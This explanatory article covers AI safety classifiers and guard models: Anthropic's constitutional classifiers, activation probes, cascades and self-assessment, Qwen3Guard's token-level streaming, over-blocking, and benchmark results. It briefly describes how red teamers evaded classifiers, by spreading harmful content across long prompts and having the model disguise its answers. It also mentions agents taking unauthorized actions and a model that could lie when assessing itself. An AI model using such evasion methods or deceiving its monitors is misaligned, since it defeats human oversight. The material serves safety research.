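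Human red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the evidence for the cheaper system comes from automated tests. Sharma and colleagues trained a version of the cheaper system on the prototype's constitution and ran it on a sample of the red teamers' prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded, and the false positive rate was about 1.7%. But the red teamers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses in the cheaper system. The figures date from early 2025, and Anthropic has since changed the design.

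### Revising the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used the same method in the summer of 2026 to revise the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. The first version was broad on purpose. Anthropic had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It judged that wrongly blocking many harmless questions was better than missing a dangerous one, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release of the whole model by weeks or months.

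Dangerous and legitimate research are also hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can exploit this by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. A very broad classifier blocks these disguised requests because it blocks ordinary research too.

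Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the classifier's over-blocking of legitimate users became a running joke, and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. At launch, the classifier had a wide "safety margin", which Anthropic's diagram shows as requests that are very likely harmless but blocked anyway.

Anthropic narrowed what the classifier blocks by writing a new constitution that describes harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on it before Anthropic retrained the classifier. Sharma and colleagues had similarly reduced false positives by listing as permitted topics that an earlier version kept blocking. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and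 molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development. For that work, Anthropic is giving vetted scientists more permissive safeguards through an access programme.

Anthropic has described the drop of about 85% in two ways. Its August announcement applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the figure doesn't measure any change for researchers, whose harmless requests may be blocked as often as before. Other evidence suggests that false alarms are now fairly rare. Anthropic charges for requests that this classifier blocks before any output, and its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories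 with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it has not published a false negative rate from before or after the change. A developer can reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, or both. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to let more through, and the company says the classifier also got better at telling the two apart. Without false negative rates, outsiders can't tell whether the change made it easier to get dangerous requests past the classifier.

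### What goes wrong with training data

When models label the data, the guard can learn their mistakes. Having several models vote on each label helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each mislabel 10% of examples independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of them. Qwen3Guard's labels came from models in one family, which presumably make some of the same mistakes, and the teacher that cleaned the labels and the guard also belong to that family. In the comparison with human labels, the F1 score was just above 90%, which limits the problem but still allows many thousands of wrong labels in a set of 1.19 million.

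Synthetic text may also fail to match its intended label. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labelled as harmful teaches the classifier to flag refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that some supposedly benign examples from their automated red teaming were so close to the restricted topics that they added noise, and the developers left all the automated red-teaming data out of their second system.

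A guard model can inherit errors from the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers from a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku than from versions with further training. They suggest that safety training leaves a model with a definition of harm that conflicts with the constitution used to train the classifier. For example, the model may treat any talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

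Human annotators disagree about some labels, and they disagree more as the question gets finer. When the Qwen team set out to test how quickly its streaming guard catches harmful text, annotators seldom agreed on the exact token at which a reply becomes unsafe. The team asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead and discarded the replies on which they still disagreed. Discarding those replies makes the labels more consistent but removes the cases that are hardest to judge, so a guard will probably do better on such a test than in use.

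A guard can also learn a shortcut that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If most of the training prompts that mention bombs are unsafe, flagging the word "bomb" lowers the loss, and the guard will flag a history student's question about the Blitz. The Qwen team's bomb and cake pair stops the guard from relying on "make", but it doesn't stop it from relying on "bomb" and may encourage it to, since the noun is the only difference between the two prompts. Training on safe text that contains the alarming word helps. Anthropic's permitted list supplies some of this text, with topics such as the chemistry of fireworks and very general information about chemical weapons.

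Finally, the training data may not resemble what users send. The second system that Sharma and colleagues built wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Its permitted list mostly covered everyday and school chemistry, although Sharma and colleagues attributed the errors mainly to the classifier's limited ability to handle technical material. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions. On real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests that the model itself would have answered, about nine times the 0.38-point increase across all traffic. The average rate for all users can therefore be much lower than the rate for people who work in the field the guard covers.

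## Screening while the model is still writing

If a guard judges only finished text, the product must either hold the reply back until the guard approves it, or show the reply as it is written and withdraw it if the guard flags it. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back a 1,000-token reply makes the user wait 20 seconds, plus the guard's running time, when they could have started reading almost at once. If the product shows the text as it is written, the user may copy the harmful part before the guard checks it.

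Reasoning models make the delay longer. At 50 tokens per second, a 10,000-token trace takes 200 seconds. If the trace turns harmful after 10 seconds, a guard that waits for the end lets the model work on the harmful task for another 190 seconds.

Screening during generation removes most of this delay, but the guard has to classify a reply before it is complete. It also still needs the prompt to interpret the reply. Reading more context increases the compute needed for each check, and a guard that screens continuously runs many checks, so compute requirements influence these designs as much as accuracy does.

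### Scoring every token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two versions of the guard model. The generative version reads a whole message and then writes its verdict. The streaming version scores each token of a reply as the main model produces it.

The streaming guard is a Qwen3 language model with classification heads added to its last layer. After each token, that layer produces a list of numbers, **h**, which represents the text so far. A head turns **h** into a verdict in two steps:

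**x** = LayerNorm(**W**₁**h**)

**y** = softmax(**W**₂**x**)

**W**₁ and **W**₂ are tables of learned weights, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. The result **y** contains three probabilities, for safe, controversial and unsafe, and a parallel layer gives the harm category. Separate sets of heads classify the prompt and the reply. The product sends the prompt to the guard and the main model at the same time, and the guard scores the prompt once, at the prompt's last token. If the conversation goes ahead, the product sends the main model's tokens to the guard one by one.

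The streaming guard stores its earlier results, so it reads each token only once. The Qwen team compared this with running the generative version every 32 tokens on the whole reply so far. For a 1,024-token reply, that means 32 checks, on 32 tokens, then 64, and so on, for a total of 16,896 tokens, while the streaming guard reads 1,024. For an 8,192-token trace, the repeated checks add up to about 1.05 million tokens, or about 128 times the length of the trace. A developer could avoid much of this by storing the generative guard's results between checks, so the comparison assumes an inefficient way of using it.

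Training a guard to score tokens requires labels for tokens, but the team's data had labels only for whole replies. When the assistant suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo, the whole reply is unsafe, but its first few words probably aren't. To find where each unsafe reply becomes unsafe, the team cut it off after every token and had several language models continue it in different ways. The generative guard then judged the completed replies. If at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the starting point.

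This test can place the start too early. Some models continue even a harmless opening with harmful text, which makes the opening look dangerous. The team therefore had a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the opening alone, without guessing what came next. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary. That token and every later one received the reply's original label, and all earlier tokens counted as safe.

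A streaming guard also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several such guards, counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging any given token, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless 1,000-token replies and 63% of harmless 10,000-token traces. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but the risk would still grow with length. Qwen3Guard reduces the problem by flagging a reply only when two tokens in a row score as unsafe or controversial.

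Judging partial text reduces accuracy somewhat. Among the 4-billion-parameter guards, the generative version averaged an F1 of 83.7% on English replies and the streaming version 81.8%. But on the team's test set of reasoning traces, the streaming version did slightly better at that size, with 85.4% against 84.0% in strict mode. It did slightly worse at 8 billion parameters and two points worse at 0.6 billion. Scoring token by token therefore doesn't seem to make traces much harder to classify.

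Finding the harmful passage quickly is harder. In nearly 86% of 813 replies without traces, the first token the guard flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked. In about 66.8% of 569 outputs that included a trace, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens, presumably counting from the marked sentence. The team attributes the delay to the informal, unstructured writing in traces. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about two and a half seconds. Stopping the model then would still save most of the computation on a long trace, but several sentences would already have gone through.

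When a guard flags a reply partway through, the system can revise the reply instead of ending the conversation. The Qwen team connected its guard to CARE, which responds to a flag by deleting recent text and steering the main model towards a safer continuation. The team set a 40-token buffer and allowed up to five retries. When a small Qwen3 model answered harmful prompts, this setup raised the share of safe outputs from 47.5% to 85.7% without a reasoning trace and from 43.8% to 72.0% with one, so more than a quarter of the outputs with a trace were still unsafe. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without a trace and 101 with one.

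### Judging the output together with its prompt

The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 could stop a reply partway through, but the classifier that did so was given only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how attackers exploited this. Some attackers scattered harmful material through a long, harmless-looking prompt so that the input classifier didn't recognize it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

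These tricks also make the protected model less capable, so an attacker who uses them to get past the classifiers gets worse answers. Anthropic's researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts that someone may well find a third that reduces it less.

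Anthropic's answer was the exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks the new tokens in batches, each time in the context of the whole exchange so far. It stores its results for the text it has already read, which limits the computation needed for repeated checks. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked on exchanges, so it didn't train a new one.

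Paid red teamers tested both designs by looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

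That is about half as many per query, but two is so few that a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four if the designs were equally easy to break. The two systems also protected different Claude models. The time attackers needed is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the red teamers' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

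The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because a Haiku-sized model now read every reply, replacing a smaller output classifier. But the refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. The extra context apparently helped the classifier recognize harmless replies as well as harmful ones.

### Sending only suspicious text to the larger classifier

A cascade reduces compute by having a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Many false positives are acceptable in the first classifier because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

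In Anthropic's first cascade, the second-stage classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If checking one exchange with the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that (0.333 of 0.433), so even escalating no exchanges would only reduce the total to 0.333. A developer who wants to use much less compute needs a first stage that uses less.

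Anthropic reported that the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The newer second-stage model and its more efficient software would have reduced compute threefold without the cascade, so the cascade itself accounts for a further factor of about 1.8. This is a little less than the 2.3 calculated from the rounded figures above.

The second classifier in a cascade checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Anthropic set its first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. Red teamers then found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. Each took an average of 33 hours to find, and no single attack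 got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI has also used a two-tier monitor for biology. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier first determines only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts.

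Recognizing biology is probably easier than recognizing a disguised attack, and a false reason for asking a biology question doesn't hide its subject. The drawback is that every biology student's homework goes to the second tier. A topic filter may also miss material whose subject is disguised.

For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI describes safeguards that stop unsafe answers during generation and automated systems that look for patterns across several conversations. The systems that look across conversations would help detect a request that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biology filters on OpenAI's API are separate from the model, so the company could turn them off for an outside test of the model's abilities. The classifiers for the later GPT-6 Astra also read the model's reasoning.

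### Reading the protected model's activations

Anthropic's first stage needs much less compute because it uses the protected model's own activations. These are long lists of numbers that a language model computes at every layer for every token, and they contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

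Let ψₜ be the activations at token *t*, joined into one long list. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results together and adds a constant *b*:

*z*ₜ = **W**ᵀψₜ + *b*

The sigmoid function σ then turns this score into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives about 95% and a score of −4 gives about 2%.

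For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe has 188,416 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe can also score any token the protected model writes, so it works the same way on a reasoning trace as on an answer.

One odd token can produce a high score in harmless text. During training, Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

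*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the 16-token average is about −3.1, and the probe still classifies the text as harmless. Averaging also delays detection slightly, so if a reply turns harmful and the scores jump from −4 to 4, the average takes eight tokens to reach 0. In a product, the probe uses a different average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

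The researchers also faced the labelling problem that the Qwen team solved by continuing partial replies. The available labels applied to whole exchanges, but the probe had to score every token. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training labels the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe then learns to give the opening a 50% probability of being harmful, which would make it useless for live screening.

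Anthropic kept the labels for whole exchanges and changed the loss function. The new loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses ℓₜ at each position:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜℓₜ, where *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The weights come from a softmax over the smoothed scores, so the positions with the highest scores count most. A very large temperature τ gives every position the same weight, and a very small one leaves only the highest score. Anthropic set τ to 1.

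Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The exponentials are about 0.018, 0.018 and 20.09, which add up to 20.12. Dividing each by the total gives the weights:

| Position | Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −4 | 0.09% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Middle | −4 | 0.09% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
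| End | 3 | 99.8% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has correctly scored the opening low and the harmful ending high, and the weighted loss is only 0.06. A plain average of the three losses would be 2.70, and training on it would push the probe to score the opening as harmful too. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.03 for a plain average. This weighting suits live screening, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

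Giving every position in a harmful exchange a low score doesn't produce a low loss. If every position scored −4, all the weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02. Training would then raise the scores until at least part of the exchange scored high.

Anthropic tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work wasn't in the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the classifier made from Haiku 4.5. Both changes to the training helped, and using them together worked best. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

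The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the other classifiers. The test also used recorded attacks that weren't written to defeat a probe. An attacker who can try again after each failure may find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks doesn't reveal.

Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. That suggests the probe and the Haiku classifier more often miss different attacks. The researchers chose the best mix of the two scores on the same data they used for the test, which usually makes a result look better than it is. But an equal mix did nearly as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on that choice.

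### The combined system

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe as its first stage and protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier made from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 1 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 31%. The probe's score alone would correspond to 73%. The larger classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but the probe's score still affects the combined one.

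In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it produced verdicts alongside the live product. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs roughly 5.5% of the compute required to run the larger classifier on everything. The earlier cascade needed about 43%, so the new system should use about one-eighth as much compute, and Anthropic measured a reduction of about that size.

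Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares the four designs, with the older one's running cost set at 100:

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
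|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because it rests on only 21 vulnerabilities in total. The final system had the lowest rate of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but a result this good would occur about half the time if it were only as robust as the cascade before it. It is fairer to group the three designs that judge the output in context. Together they had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

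Even that calculation treats each query as a separate trial, although red teamers learn from one attempt to the next. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. So judging the output in context probably makes a system harder to break. The probe let the system run on far less compute without any visible loss of robustness, but it is still unclear whether it made the system more robust.

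### Asking the protected model to review itself

Anthropic has also tried using the protected model itself as the reviewer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the system follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then briefly states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

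The method needs little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. A separate guard of the same size would have to process the whole conversation again. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%. Users don't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation. A reasoning trace that the model wrote just before its answer would normally still be in memory too, so the model could consider its own reasoning in the assessment.

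To teach Claude to do this well, Anthropic first trained it on assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had been given the full safety rules. Anthropic computed the loss only on the assessments, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful conversations in the training data. A second round of training rewarded it for correct verdicts and categories, a valid format, and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

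On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, the figure was 94%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss, and self-assessment could catch less than 78% of all harmful conversations. The training has the same limitation, since Claude learns from a stronger model that has its own blind spots.

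More capable models were much better at the task. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false positive rate. Anthropic also trained versions without any examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud. These versions still caught nearly as many of those violations, which suggests that they were using a general understanding of harm and had not just memorized the categories in their training data.

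Self-assessment performed poorly as a live block, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, because a blocked attacker learns which wording caused the block and can try another. Feedback is surely part of the reason, but it doesn't seem enough to explain such a weak result, since every live guard gives attackers the same information. The red teamers who attacked the Constitutional Classifiers could also see when the system stopped them, and they rarely succeeded, though the tests were different and the success rates aren't comparable.

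The false positive rate would also be a problem, because blocking 1% of harmless conversations would mean refusing about twenty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's combined system refuses. And since the assessment comes after the response, a product that used it to block would have to hold back the finished text until the assessment was done, a delay that streaming guards avoid.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment in the background. Each night, the system groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. With a 1% false positive rate, grouping reduces the number of harmless accounts sent to the team. If false flags were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations in a day would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more. But a security researcher's legitimate work looks suspicious every time, so the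 false flags on that account are not independent. An administrator can describe the permitted work in a note added to the instruction, and the model then does not flag activity that fits the description.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment, used this way, has revealed large-scale misuse since June 2026 that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it helped expose a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user hadn't authorized.

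### Independence against context

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a small separate guard cannot follow a complicated conversation but is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. A model that assesses its own output understands the conversation as well as it ever will, but a prompt that tricked it into answering may also trick it into approving the answer.

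Some evidence suggests that a model can recognize harm it failed to refuse. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an evaluation of commercial guards, found that asking general-purpose models whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialized products. The same models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. These are old models, but the finding explains how a second check by the same model can be useful, since judging a question is a different task from answering it.

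With live blocking, more than half of the attacks still worked, so the model's understanding of the conversation was not enough protection against people who could adjust their prompts. When the model flags misuse in the background instead, most offenders don't know they have been flagged and have no reason to disguise their next request. The model's knowledge of the context is then worth more than a separate classifier's independence, particularly for misuse that becomes clear only over many messages.

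A linear probe falls between the two. It depends on the protected model's activations, so an attack that changes how the model represents a request could mislead the probe as well. But the probe doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't instruct it to change its verdict. It also uses the context that the model has already processed, which takes almost no extra compute. An attacker would have to defeat a separate classifier in another way, which is a good reason to prefer combining it with the probe for live blocking.

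O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse over many turns, and fixed outside controls that the model can't get around by persuasion. Outside controls matter more when the concern is the model's own conduct because, as 凤凰网 points out, a model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie when assessing those answers.

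## How guard models are tested and what their mistakes cost

Researchers test a guard model on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled texts, and count how often its verdicts differ from the labels. ToxicChat, for example, contains prompts that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, and about 7% of its test prompts are toxic. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written material and has separate labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. XSTest is meant to expose over-blocking with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, which it combines with 200 unsafe prompts.

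*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven benchmarks into one test. The benchmarks define harm differently, so Hu wrote a rule for each that converts its labels into "flag" or "do not flag". BeaverTails sorts pairs of prompts and responses into 14 harm categories, and Hu's rule flags a pair that falls into any of them. ToxiGen contains statements that people scored for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu flagged those that scored 4 or 5, passed those that scored 1 or 2, and left out those that scored 3. Leaving out the 3s makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline statements, which are probably the hardest to judge.

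Hu took about 200 items from each benchmark, roughly half of them harmful, because a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful items. To check the conversion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items under the benchmarks' own policies without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with Hu's labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The conversion therefore seems faithful to the original benchmarks, although those benchmarks disagree with one another about what is harmful.

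### What an F1 score hides

Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Hu tested several general-purpose language models as guards. Gemma 2 9B had an F1 score of 82.4%, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had 81.3%. But Gemma flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while the reasoning model flagged 17% and missed 21%. Gemma would therefore be much better for a developer who cares mainly about catching harmful items, and the reasoning model for one who cares mainly about not flagging harmless ones.

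F1 depends on the share of unsafe items, so the same guard can also score very differently on two benchmarks. A guard with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 83% on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, and about 51% on ToxicChat, where 7% are toxic. A low score on ToxicChat may therefore reflect the dataset's small share of toxic prompts more than the quality of the guard.

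A guard's F1 score depends on its threshold, and researchers often report it only at the default setting. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialized fields, compares guards at fixed false positive rates instead. NVIDIA's Aegis guard has a defensive version, which treats doubtful content as unsafe, and a permissive version, which lets it through. At a 1% false positive rate, the defensive version caught 43.5% of harmful prompts on average and the permissive version caught 46.0%. At a 5% rate, they caught 75.4% and 75.6%. The defensive version caught no more than the permissive one at either rate, so most of the difference between them on this test came from their default thresholds.

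*ExpGuard* found that the original Llama Guard caught only 32.1% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmful responses on public benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. Llama Guard is an old model, but these figures show how much recall a guard can lose when its developer allows few false alarms.

ShieldGemma's results show how much a mismatch between a guard model's policy and a test's can matter. Its policy covers four types of harm, and in Hu's test it missed 50.2% of the harmful items, including most from BeaverTails. These misses matter to a developer who wants to block all 14 of BeaverTails' categories, but much less to one who needs only ShieldGemma's four.

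Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with ShieldGemma models showing much higher recall than precision. ShieldGemma judges text against a guideline supplied with each request, so different guidelines may explain the conflict. Differences in the threshold and test items may also have contributed. A developer can't assume from one published test that ShieldGemma will be strict or lenient.

Scores can be too high when the test data resembles the training data. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with the benchmarks that share their names, so Hu reports those results separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and recorded a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The researchers suggest that guards may have been trained on benchmark data. The new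 prompts may also have been harder, which could explain part of the drop.

### Comparing current guards

For its 2026 comparison, Artificial Analysis tested guard models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The models included Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's moderation service and several of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards. NVIDIA, which sells guards, was a partner in the comparison, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It published the prompts and policies it used, which makes the work easier to check.

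No guard was best overall in the comparison. Some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, while others blocked fewer of both. Artificial Analysis suggests that social platforms and creative tools may prefer a guard that rarely blocks safe content, while child-safety and clinical products need high recall even if it means more false alarms.

Artificial Analysis's headline score averages the F1 from the three datasets with equal weight. XSTest's 450 prompts therefore count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083, and a guard that handles alarming but harmless wording well can raise its average a lot on a small dataset. WildGuard also has an advantage on WildGuardTest because of the overlap in its training data. Artificial Analysis scored only prompts, so a guard could rank highly even if it judges answers poorly.

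*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) gives more detailed error rates. It compares fifteen guards in one run, but it also presents a new guard, so its developers also have an interest in the outcome. The table covers four guards from other companies on three of the paper's test sets. Each pair of percentages gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate. Recall is 100% minus the false negative rate. The delay is the median time per request when the guard handles one request at a time.

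| Guard | Robust-clean | Robust-in | Robust-out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 4% / 26% | 7% / 39% | 0% / 42% | 243 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% / 43% | 8% / 38% | 1% / 66% | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% / 38% | 24% / 16% | 5% / 69% | 86 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9% / 32% | 13% / 27% | 18% / 51% | 21 ms |

Llama Guard 4 has the highest recall of the four models on one test set and the lowest on another, so an average would hide how much its recall varies. It isn't clearly better than the older Llama Guard 3 8B. Nemotron has the best recall on two of the three sets but takes almost four times as long as the Llama Guard model of the same size. NVIDIA's template specifies structured output with separate verdicts and categories, and generating the extra tokens may account for much of the delay.

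HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers also check for leaked test data, and they flag Nemotron's results on Aegis 2.0, another NVIDIA dataset. Nemotron's F1 there was 87% on prompts and 86% on responses, compared with between 68% and 72% on the three sets in the table.

Hu's academic study partly supports these results. In it, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of harmful items, close to the 38% it missed on Robust-in. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 8B, Llama Guard 4 and NemotronGuard had higher precision than recall. Three groups using different data therefore agree that Llama Guard 3 8B tends to miss harm more than it over-blocks. Hu tested older guards, so the study's results can't confirm how the newest ones rank.

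Hu also found that all four dedicated guards in the study had lower false-alarm rates than the 32.9% average for six general-purpose models. That average is easy to beat because one of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of harmless items. Without it, the average would fall to about 22%. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested for reference but left out of the average, flagged only 6% of harmless items but missed 25% of harmful ones.

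### When harm is rare

About half the items in Hu's test are harmful, but very little ordinary traffic is. Suppose that one million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and a guard has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It catches 90 of the harmful exchanges and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags are right, a precision of about 8%.

If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then:

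precision = π*R* ÷ (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The next table keeps the guard's recall and false positive rate the same and changes only the amount of harm:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

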